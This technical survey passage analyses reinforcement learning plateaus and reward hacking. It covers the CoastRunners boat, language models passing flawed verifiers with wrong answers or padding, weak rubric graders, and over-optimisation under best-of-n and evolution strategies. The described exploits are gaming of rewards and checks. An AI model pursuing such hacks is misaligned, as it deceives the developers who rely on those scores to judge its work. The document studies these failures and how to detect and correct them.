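To restart a policy that has become nearly certain, the developer has to return to the starting policy, or to a copy saved before the entropy fell, and loses whatever the policy has learned since. Drawing new random samples isn't enough, because the policy would keep producing the same output.

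Training again from scratch can be worthwhile when a policy settled on a bad output by chance. If each run has a 24% chance of doing so, the chance that five independent runs all do is below 0.1%. Mei and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the best of several independent runs of natural policy gradient converges quickly to the best output, and that the number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

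The plateaus in Cui and colleagues' experiments are less likely to be bad luck, because they appeared in all 11 models, and three algorithms gave the same curve for the same model. If the model and the data determine the curve, a new run with the same starting policy and data should end near the same ceiling. To get past it, the developer would have to change something, such as the training problems or how strongly the updates reinforce tokens that are already common.

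## Reward hacking compared with getting stuck

A developer who tries to get a policy off a plateau assumes that more proxy reward would be good. If the behaviour that scores highest on the proxy is bad, it may be better to stop at the plateau. A policy that behaves badly because it got stuck can look just like one that behaves badly because it learned what the proxy rewards.

### Three causes of bad behaviour

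Suppose the ground truth reward is 1 for good behaviour and 0 for bad behaviour. Training against a proxy reward can then produce a bad result in three ways.

| Name | Proxy reward for good behaviour | Proxy reward for bad behaviour | Effect of better optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad optimum | 0.8 | 1 | The bad behaviour becomes more certain |
| Bad trap | 1 | 0.8 | The policy moves on to the good behaviour |
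| Plain stall | 1 | 0 | The policy moves on to the good behaviour |

In a *bad optimum*, some bad behaviour scores at least as high on the proxy as every good one. In a *bad trap*, a good behaviour scores highest, but the policy has settled on a bad behaviour that the proxy overrates. In a *plain stall*, the proxy scores behaviour roughly correctly, and the policy is stuck for one of the reasons given in earlier sections.

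A policy in a bad optimum or a bad trap has gained proxy reward by behaving badly, so both count as reward hacking as defined here. Better exploration can get a policy out of a bad trap, but it only makes a policy reach a bad optimum sooner, so the developer has to fix a bad optimum by correcting the reward.

### The boat and the cheetah

Most people would say the goal of the boat-racing game CoastRunners is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy trained on this score that learned to circle in a lagoon and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the policy scored 20% more on average than human players.

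The comparison with human players doesn't settle which case this is, because the players may have been trying to win the race. But OpenAI reports that circling earned more points than anyone can earn by completing the course normally. The highest-scoring behaviour therefore can't be a normal finish, so the boat was in a bad optimum. DeepMind (2020) likewise says that the points for targets made going in circles the optimal policy.

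HalfCheetah is harder to classify. It is a simulated two-legged robot that can move only forwards or backwards and is rewarded for its velocity. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes a policy that learned to move forward while lying on its back. His best guess is that the policy first learned from random movements that falling forward earned more reward than standing still, and then that one big push produced a backflip and a little more reward. Once it was flipping reliably, he suggests, it was easier to learn to wriggle along on its back than to get up and run.

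If this story is right and upright running is faster, the cheetah was in a bad trap. If moving on its back were faster than any upright gait, that gait would be a bad optimum. Irpan gives no speeds for the two gaits, so the classification rests on his judgement. It also depends on what the designer wants. If only speed matters, velocity is an exact reward, and the cheetah was in a plain stall at a mediocre behaviour.

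Irpan's second failed run is more clearly a case of getting stuck. The task was to move the end of a two-part arm to a target, with a reward based on distance. The initial random parameters produced extreme forces at every joint, so the arm spun very fast. Stopping it would have taken several exploratory actions in a row, and the policy never found them. Spinning was bad behaviour, and it didn't earn more reward than it should have.

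Irpan thought poor local optima were much more common than reward hacking, which he called the exception. He reserved "reward hacking" for behaviour that earns more reward than the intended solution, so hacks in his sense are undesirable optima of the reward. He was also writing in 2018, mainly about games and simulated robots. The language-model experiments below include many cases of hacking, although their designers were looking for it.

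### Starting from good behaviour

The definitions suggest that we can distinguish a bad optimum from the other two cases by starting training from the intended behaviour, with the same proxy, and seeing whether the policy moves away from it. With exact gradients and small steps, the expected proxy reward never falls, so a policy that starts at the proxy's best behaviour can't move to a lower-scoring one. A cheetah that starts as a fast upright runner should therefore keep running upright if lying on its back is only a bad optimum, while a boat that starts by racing like a skilled human could still learn to circle.

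The starting behaviour has to be the best one available. A policy that starts with a decent behaviour scoring 0.5 on the proxy may move to a bad trap scoring 0.8, even though the ideal behaviour scores 1. The developer should also check that the proxy reward rose as the policy left its starting behaviour. If it fell, a more likely explanation is that the steps were too large or the samples unlucky.

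If the policy stays, the evidence is weaker, because the policy may not have found the hack yet. For example, a policy might have two outputs, each with its own logit, with a proxy reward of 0.8 for the good output and 1 for the hack. If the hack starts at a probability of 1%, it takes about 270 units of time to reach 50%, but if it starts at one in a million, it takes about 2.5 million. A developer who suspects a particular hack can shorten the test by first training the policy to produce it 10% of the time. The hack then takes about 33 units to reach 50%, whereas it would lose probability if its proxy reward were lower than the good output's.

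When the developer already has examples of both behaviours, it is simpler to compare their proxy rewards directly, as OpenAI did for the boat. Training is still useful for finding hacks that nobody has thought of.

### When a hack and a correct answer earn the same reward

If a verifier gives hacks and correct answers the same reward, the proxy has both good and bad optima, and which one the policy reaches depends on where it starts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* analyses this case for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. It tracks the *hacked share* q, the fraction of accepted answers that are hacks.

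For a policy with one correct answer, one hack and one failure, each with its own logit, the logit rule gives

rate of growth of ln(q/(1 − q)) = p(1 − p) · (2q − 1)

where p is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer. The hacked share grows if q is above one half and shrinks if it is below, so whichever accepted answer is already more common gains on the other. In the paper's general formula, shared parameters can shift this threshold. If the changes that favour correct answers over failures also favour hacks over correct answers, the hacked share can grow from a much lower start.

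The paper simulated a policy with shared parameters from three starting points. When the initial hacked share was 50%, correctness fell throughout. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, and at 10%, both correctness and verifier reward rose. So even if a policy that starts with few hacks stays good, the verifier may not be safe for one that starts with more.

A language model trained on a similar verifier learned to pass it with wrong answers. The task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint in which the last two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. The model, Qwen2-0.5B, first learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% failures. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test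 prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. This task made the hack unusually easy to learn, so the result can't be used to estimate how often such hacking happens.

The paper also proves that monitoring the training record alone cannot detect this problem. The updates depend only on what the verifier accepts, so training would have produced the same record if every accepted answer had been correct. The developer therefore needs labels from another source. The paper proposes auditing some of the accepted answers and pushing the policy away from any hacks found, while removing the part of that push that would change how fast acceptance grows. The language model reached 97.2% correctness when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were.

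### Reward errors that do no harm

Some reward errors barely affect training. Shang and colleagues identify two kinds of *benign error*, in addition to the beneficial errors described earlier.

One kind of reward error that usually has little effect is a wrong reward below the policy's average proxy reward at the start of training. That average never falls, so the output always has a negative advantage, and its own contribution to the update always lowers its logit. If the average starts at 0.2, it matters little whether a poor answer gets −0.5 or −0.9. The exceptions are when the output is actually the best one, so the low reward suppresses the behaviour the designers want, and when it is similar to outputs with above-average rewards, so training can still raise its probability.

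The other kind is a wrong reward for an output that the policy almost never produces. Such an output has little influence on the update, so even if the error is as large as the proxy allows and the output is a bad optimum, the policy trains for a while almost exactly as it would on the ground truth.

Shang and colleagues based a new measure of reward models, *harm-aware accuracy*, on these categories. It works like ordinary ranking accuracy, but ignores a wrong ranking if every worse output scores below the policy's average proxy reward. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 0.3 and a worse one 0.4. This counts as an error if the policy's average is 0.35, but not if it is 0.5, because training would then make both answers less likely.

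They tested harm-aware accuracy by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as the ground truth. It usually predicted the gain in ground truth reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to errors on improbable outputs didn't consistently help.

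Part of the problem may be that harm-aware accuracy can fail to penalize a harmful error. When the average reward is 0.5, training also makes the preferred answer, with its reward of 0.3, less likely, and that answer may be the best one available. Shang and colleagues add that rankings contain only coarse information about the ground truth reward, and that benchmarks often don't cover the relevant prompts and outputs.

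### Weak graders and incomplete rubrics

For open-ended questions, developers often replace the answer checker with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt, and use a language model to grade each response against it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak grader with a strong one by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with GRPO, changing only the grader. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference. On responses from the untrained policy, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

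Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. These figures are conservative because a credit didn't count as wrong if even one panel member accepted it.

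On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450 while the weak grader's scores kept rising. This was in effect an accidental start-from-good test, because the policy reached better behaviour and training then moved it away. The policy trained with the strong grader kept improving to the end.

Most of the hacks exploited ordinary grading mistakes. Graders accepted an answer that met half of a two-part criterion, credited claims that the response only implied, or treated a related topic as the right one. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each type made up nearly the same share for both graders. These shares also hardly changed during training, so the policy produced more of the same kinds of hacks rather than new ones.

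A stronger grader solved only part of the problem. On medical questions, three model judges using the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong grader to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but they were less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The rubric may explain this, since about 90% of its weight was for including something and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out, but Mahmoud and colleagues describe this explanation as correlational. They also ran each configuration only once and used a panel of models rather than people as their reference.

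Incomplete checks cause similar trouble when a program grades the responses. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models to satisfy constraints such as including exactly five numbers. The verifier didn't check whether the response answered the user's request. Across five model settings, the average share of test prompts with all constraints satisfied rose from 27% to 45%, while a language-model judge's rating of response quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. A response that satisfied the constraints and answered the request would have earned just as much reward, so the good behaviour was also an optimum of the proxy, but neglecting the request was easier.

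Their remedy uses the original model to estimate how likely a response would be if the prompt contained only the request. Rewarding this likelihood directly produced a new hack, in which the policy repeated predictable phrases. Yoon and colleagues therefore gave a small bonus for likelihoods within a set range and no reward at all above it. Constraint satisfaction then rose to only 35%, but quality stayed at 4.6.

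### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact one

Most of these experiments had to use other models as the ground truth. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate the ground truth exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and the policy has to explain the decision by citing the features that determined it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can find every smallest set of features that guarantees the decision. The exact reward depends on whether an explanation cites one of these sets and nothing irrelevant.

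The researchers degraded this verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on each version. The model started with an exact reward of 0.731 on rule sets it hadn't trained on. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used in training | Final exact reward | Steps with no learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Uses outdated rules, with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
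| Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 | 26 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 | 0 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 | 0 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.714 | 137 |
| Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.692 | 75 |
| Checks only that the cited features guarantee the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |

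The last two verifiers led to hacking. Citing nearly every feature guarantees the decision, so the policy padded its explanations. In one run on the last verifier, the average number of citations rose from 6.0 to 7.5, and the verifier's score reached 0.940 on the test episodes while the exact reward fell to 0.667. An explanation that cited only the right features would also have received the maximum score, so this proxy, too, has both good and bad optima.

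The verifier that checked only the decision led to a stall instead. Almost every answer already contained the right decision, so all the answers in a group got the same reward on 137 of the 150 steps. The explanations were still poor. As in a plain stall, there was no gradient, but getting off this plateau would require a different reward because the proxy reward was already at its maximum.

Before training, the researchers measured each verifier's *selection error*, the chance that it gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, with ties counting as half. Verifiers that mostly ranked explanations correctly did little damage, even if their scores were far too low. In the original runs, the damage compared with exact training was roughly proportional to the selection error times the share of steps with a learning signal. When that product was the same, verifiers that scored explanations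 too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low.

When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software and models, the verifier that missed padding did damage in all ten comparisons, and in seven of them the damage exceeded two standard errors. But the damage was much smaller, at 0.017 to 0.096 instead of 0.218, and they couldn't explain the difference.

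### Does stalling protect against hacking?

These results raise the possibility that stalling is sometimes useful. Hacks may be rare under the starting policy, and training may hardly reinforce rare outputs and end before hacks become common. The weakness that keeps a policy from finding the best solution would then also keep it from finding hacks.

Many hacks aren't rare even early in training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs with the weak grader, the panel already rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria at the first measurement. Arunkumar and colleagues' policy already cited about six features per explanation before it learned to cite more. The argument is more plausible for elaborate exploits, such as circling in a lagoon in time with the targets, than for doing only part of the task or adding padding.

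If a hack really is rare, training does reinforce it slowly at first. Shang and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for exact gradients. Suppose the proxy and the ground truth reward differ by at most 1, only on a set of rare outputs, and no output's feature vector is longer than 1. Training on either reward then gives policies that differ by at most 5 percentage points in the probability of any set of outputs up to time T, provided the rare outputs start with a total probability of at most

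0.1 / exp(10T)

This limit shrinks exponentially with training time. It is about 5 in a million for T = 1, 2 in 10 billion for T = 2, and 4 × 10^−45 for T = 10. The worked examples in earlier sections ran for tens or hundreds of units of time, where the guarantee covers practically nothing.

The guarantee describes the worst case, and the actual protection can be much better. In the two-output example with separate logits and rewards of 1 and 0, a hack that starts at a probability of 2.6% reaches only 5% by T = 10. A hack that starts at one in a million takes about 500,000 units of time to reach 10%.

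Shared parameters can remove most of this protection. If the hack resembles behaviour that training is reinforcing, its logit rises along with that behaviour's, however rarely the policy produces the hack. If its logit grows faster than the average by 0.1 per unit of time, the hack's probability grows exponentially, from one in a million to 10% in about 115 units. After that, the hack is common enough for its own reward to reinforce it.

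The protection is also weaker for a policy that is stalled because it nearly always fails than for one that often succeeds. If the average reward is already 0.9, a hack that earns 1 has an advantage of only 0.1. If the average is near zero, the same hack has an advantage of nearly 1, and when the other seven answers in a group of eight fail, GRPO gives the hack the same large update it would give a correct answer. If hacks make up 0.1% of answers and correct ones 0.01%, training rewards ten hacks for every correct answer.

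Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment gives the argument some support. The verifier that checked only the decision had a selection error of about 50%, the highest of any verifier, yet the policy's exact reward fell only from 0.731 to 0.714 because training hardly changed the policy. The stall also prevented the improvement that exact training achieved. Stalling wasn't reliably safe either, since in one of the repeat runs, training that stalled in the same way did as much damage as training with the verifier that missed padding. The policy can drift on the few steps that still have a signal, and a verifier that gives nearly every answer full marks doesn't detect the decline.

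### Longer training, abler models and more exploration

Even if a hack is rare enough to ignore in a short training run, the policy may find it in a longer one. A developer who sees a flat reward curve may keep training in the hope of a sudden jump like the one Sun and colleagues observed. The extra time allows the policy to find a rare hack as well as a rare solution, and the jump in reward would look the same in either case.

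A hack that is rare for one model may also be common for a more capable one. This concern goes back at least to Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's 2022 study of misspecified rewards, and the newer evidence is mixed. When Arunkumar and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini more supervised training, its initial exact reward rose from 0.672 to 0.764. The damage from the verifier that missed padding then rose from 0.017, which could have been chance, to 0.087. The better-trained model could exploit a flaw that the weaker one mostly couldn't. Mahmoud and colleagues, however, found nearly the same rate of exploitation in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, possibly because vague and half-complete answers are easy for all of them. Greater capability should matter more for hacks that take skill.

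Methods that restore exploration also weaken the protection. A group of 64 answers is nearly eight times as likely as a group of eight to include a very rare output, whether that output is a correct solution or a hack. A higher sampling temperature and looser clipping aren't selective either. Mei and Osband's method gives extra weight to rare outputs with a positive advantage, but that advantage is computed from the proxy. These methods can free a policy from a plain stall or a bad trap, but they can also bring it to a bad optimum sooner.

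Demonstrations are more selective, because they raise the probability of behaviour that a person has chosen. OpenAI suggested them as a remedy for the boat, since nearly all human players would try to finish the race. If hacks and correct answers earn the same reward, starting with few hacks may be enough to keep the policy giving correct answers. But if the hack earns more, as circling did in the boat race, a policy that starts from demonstrations and then trains on the reward can still switch to the hack once it discovers it.

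## One imperfect reward under search and under training

A developer can use a proxy reward without training the policy. In *best-of-n sampling*, a simple stochastic search, the developer draws n outputs from a fixed policy for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Comparing this with policy gradient on the same reward helps distinguish failures caused by the reward from failures caused by how a method uses it.

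### Choosing the best of n samples

Best-of-n depends only on how the reward ranks the outputs. If the policy produces the top-ranked output with probability p, the n samples include it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

A flat reward therefore doesn't slow search down. The best output in the earlier squeezed-reward table has a probability of 0.1%. With 1,000 samples, search returns that output about 63% of the time, whether the reward is squeezed or spread out.

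Best-of-n also doesn't get stuck on a mediocre output. In the example with 82 outputs, the policy trained on the accurate reward stalled at a reward near 0.8. Best-of-n with 100 samples from the same starting policy returns the best output 63% of the time and the mediocre one almost all the rest of the time, for an expected reward of about 0.93. With 300 samples, it returns the best output 95% of the time.

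Best-of-n has to generate n outputs for every prompt, for as long as the policy is in use. It also can't make the policy more likely to produce a rare output, so it needs about 693,000 samples for an even chance of finding one with a probability of one in a million. Training on easier problems first can sometimes raise that probability.

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, meaning that no other reward model leads to a higher expected ground truth reward for the same policy and n. Given any set of n samples, a perfectly accurate model ranks them as the ground truth does, so it picks the best one. Since no other model can do better on any set, none can do better on average over all sets.

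The argument fails for policy gradient because its updates depend on the gaps between rewards as well as their order, as described in the section on reward variance.

### The same formula finds the hack

An almost perfect ranking has no such guarantee. Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 outputs correctly except that it puts one bad output first. It gets at most 999 of the 499,500 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is at least 99.8%. But with enough samples, best-of-n almost always returns the bad output.

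For example, suppose a policy produces a good output 10% of the time, a hack 0.1% of the time and a failure otherwise. The proxy reward is 0.9 for the good output, 1 for the hack and 0 for a failure, while the ground truth reward is 1 for the good output and 0 for everything else.

| Samples | Returns the good output | Returns the hack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 64.5% | 1.0% |
| 44 | 94.8% | 4.3% |
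| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The proxy reward rises with every extra sample, but the ground truth reward peaks at 44 samples and then falls. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

Policy gradient behaves very differently from search on the same reward. If all failures are treated as a single output, each output has its own logit, and the gradients are exact, the policy produces the good output with 95% probability after about 21 units of time. The hack takes over only after more than a million units, because training reinforces rare outputs so slowly.

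Training can also do more damage than best-of-n. If a verifier only accepts or rejects, correct answers and accepted hacks get the same score, so best-of-n with random tie-breaking picks them in the proportions the policy already produces. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, hacks made up about 56% of the accepted answers before GRPO. For any n, best-of-n could therefore have raised correctness from 30.5% to at most about 44%, whereas GRPO lowered it to 2.2%.

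### Over-optimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first systematic comparison of best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same imperfect rewards. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the ground truth and labelled pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised against each proxy with best-of-n or PPO. In the main comparison, they varied the size of the proxy and kept the starting policy and the number of labels fixed.

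They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy by the KL divergence, and wrote d for its square root. For best-of-n, a standard formula gives the divergence as ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. The gain in ground truth reward, R, closely followed one of two curves:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. The gain falls to zero at d = 5, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion samples, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

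Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right close to the start, because its slope there is infinite. For both methods, larger proxy models had a smaller β and so less over-optimisation. Proxies of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

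Which method over-optimises more depends on the measure used to compare them. At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning had gained less and over-optimised less than best-of-n. At the same proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning at first gained less ground truth reward for each gain in proxy reward and then reached a higher peak. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare methods, because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward that also increase the divergence.

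In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty didn't improve the ground truth reward at a given KL divergence. It acted like stopping the run early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the curves to optimisation producing outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy don't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the ground truth plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the ground truth's variance. Selecting for proxy reward then raises the ground truth reward, on average, by 80% as much as the proxy reward, so the ground truth reward never falls.

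The study's main weakness is that its ground truth was itself a reward model, so the curves don't show any disagreement between that model and people. The researchers also used only one family of models and mostly default PPO settings.

### What later work changed

The reinforcement learning curve also describes methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the ground truth. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. More recent training runs show the same rise and fall, including Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs with a weak grader.

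Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, every response has an independent, normally distributed ground truth reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. If M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence, then

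gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit, K, applies because a policy close to its starting point can't be very selective. The second applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and provide no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The best of m normally distributed rewards is on average at most σ · √(2 · ln m) above the mean, which with m = 2pM gives nearly the same expression.

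The gains from more data grow very slowly under this formula. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit by only about 37%. The useful divergence grows with ln(M), so for large M, doubling the divergence requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. A real reward model also generalises to responses that nobody compared, which the formula represents only crudely through p.

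Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They kept the reference policy and the number of comparisons per prompt fixed, and increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak ground truth reward under best-of-n, and a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The √(ln M) curve fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

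Aouad and colleagues got much the same results when they replaced best-of-n with *exponential tilting*, which reweights 8,192 samples from the reference policy in proportion to exp(reward/τ). The tilted distribution is the optimum under a KL penalty of strength τ, which training would reach if it never stalled. They didn't train a policy, so their results describe this optimum but don't show whether policy gradient would reach it.

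### Searching over the parameters

Best-of-n searches over outputs. An *evolution strategy* searches over the policy's parameters instead. It makes N copies of the model, adds different random noise to the parameters of each, and measures the reward of every copy. It then updates the original:

new parameters = old parameters + α · average of (score × noise)

The score is each copy's reward, normalised within the group as in GRPO, and α sets the step size. Koenig and colleagues' program search accepts or rejects one random change at a time, while this method combines all N changes. This method needs no gradient calculation, but it stalls if every copy earns the same reward.

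*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with PPO and GRPO on Countdown, where the task is to combine given numbers to reach a target. For each base model, all the methods evaluated the same total number of training samples. The researchers tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model but used the same evolution strategy settings for every model, with only 30 copies. The table gives the accuracy for four of the seven models.

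| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |

The smallest Qwen model almost never succeeds, so GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce. Qiu and colleagues suggest that changing the parameters can create a better model even if the original hasn't sampled a good answer.

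The advantage may be specific to some models. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, where it already solved 20.5% of the problems. It reached 74.5% with GRPO, 75.1% with 100 iterations of an evolution strategy and 78.6% with 300.

### The claim of less reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer concisely, with a reward that depended only on how close an answer's length was to the length of the shortest correct answer, so a wrong answer of the right length could earn full reward. When trained using GRPO with little or no KL penalty, the model sometimes learned to output short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy reached a similar reward without any KL penalty, and the researchers saw no such hacking in its runs.

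The evidence is thin because it comes from one model and one simple reward, with four runs per setting. A stronger KL penalty also stopped GRPO's hacking. With that penalty, GRPO reached a reward of 0.911, compared with 0.919 for the better of the two evolution strategy settings, and diverged about twice as far from the base model.

The proposed explanation is that an evolution strategy maximises the expected reward after random noise is added to the parameters, as *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) states the objective, rather than the reward at a single setting. A hack that works only at very precise parameter values would then score badly, because it would fail in most of the noisy copies.

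This explanation requires good behaviour to survive small changes to the parameters better than the hack does, as a one-parameter example shows. Suppose the reward has two bell-shaped peaks, a hack of height 1 and good behaviour of height 0.9, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the hack's peak has a width of 0.5 and the good one a width of 3, averaging over the noise lowers them to 0.45 and 0.85 respectively, so the good behaviour scores higher. If the widths are swapped, the averages are 0.95 for the hack and 0.40 for the good behaviour. A crude hack such as padding might survive small parameter changes very well. Qiu and colleagues say that direct evidence for their broader account of the smoothing is still missing.

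They also took the low KL divergence as a sign that the model had kept its other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) objects that they didn't thoroughly analyse how the model degrades during continued training and relied mostly on a single dataset. Hoy and colleagues tested this by training one model on four tasks in sequence, with no KL penalty for either method. On Countdown alone, the evolution strategy diverged less than GRPO (0.21 against 0.38). But training on mathematics then shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62, compared with 0.01 under GRPO. Over the four tasks, accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. On an instruction-following test, the evolution strategy did better.

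Hoy and colleagues explain the drift as a random walk. Most directions in parameter space hardly affect the task, so noise accumulates along them. They derive a squared distance from the start of about α² · d · T/N after T iterations, where d is now the number of parameters. With α = 0.00075, 4 billion parameters, 100 iterations and 30 copies, the formula gives a distance of about 87. They measured 87.3 after the first task, compared with 1.0 for GRPO.

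Despite that difference, accuracy never dropped sharply at the points they tested on the straight line between the two trained models, so there was no sign that either method had escaped a local optimum where the other was stuck. These tests measured accuracy and forgetting, so they weaken the claim about low divergence but don't settle the claim about reward hacking.

### A policy that controls a search

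Reinforcement learning can also train a policy to run a stochastic search, and the policy can then get stuck even if the search doesn't. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) studies this on OneMax, a standard test problem. The search must find a hidden string of n bits, and each guess is scored by the number of bits it has right.

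The search was an evolutionary algorithm that keeps one string. At each step it makes λ mutated copies, combines the best of them with the current string in λ ways, and keeps the result if it is at least as good. The policy looks at the current score and chooses λ. A larger λ costs more evaluations per step but helps near the end, when improvements are rare. The reward at each step was

improvement in score − number of evaluations

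The learner, DDQN, estimates the total future reward of each choice and usually takes the one with the highest estimate, so it isn't a policy gradient method. It sometimes found good policies early on, but then shifted to choosing λ = 1 almost everywhere and kept doing so. Choosing λ = 1 uses only about two evaluations per step, so the benefit is immediate, but the full drawback appears much later.

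Over a complete run, the rewards add up to the total improvement minus the number of evaluations. The starting string fixes the total improvement, so the undiscounted sum correctly favors the policy that needs the fewest evaluations. However, the learner discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, which gives a penalty 500 steps ahead less than 1% of its full weight. This may have made small populations look better than they were.

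Nguyen and colleagues blame the problem on too little exploration, but making the learner choose at random up to 50% of the time, instead of 20%, didn't solve it. They then changed only the reward, keeping the learner and the training budget fixed. The table shows how many evaluations the best policies found in ten runs needed on average, so it leaves out much of the later decline.

| Reward | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 300 |
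|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 644 | 1,409 | 2,500 |
| Original divided by n | 584 | 1,364 | 2,078 |
| Original plus 3 | 681 | 1,579 | 2,584 |
| Original minus 3 | 542 | 1,195 | 1,944 |
| Original minus 5 | 552 | 1,134 | 1,835 |
| Near-optimal policy, for comparison | 531 | 1,122 | 1,725 |

Subtracting a constant helped and adding one hurt. The best constant varied with n, so Nguyen and colleagues also set it automatically from the rewards seen before learning began. This worked about as well as the best fixed value. At n = 500, the automatic setting needed fewer evaluations than a rule derived from theory (3,040 against 3,237), but at n = 2,000 it was slightly worse than that rule.

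Their explanation is that a lower reward makes the learner's initial estimates too optimistic. Each choice it tries turns out worse than expected, so the choices it hasn't tried look better, and it tries them next. In support, they found that the policy changed its choices far more during training with the shifted reward.

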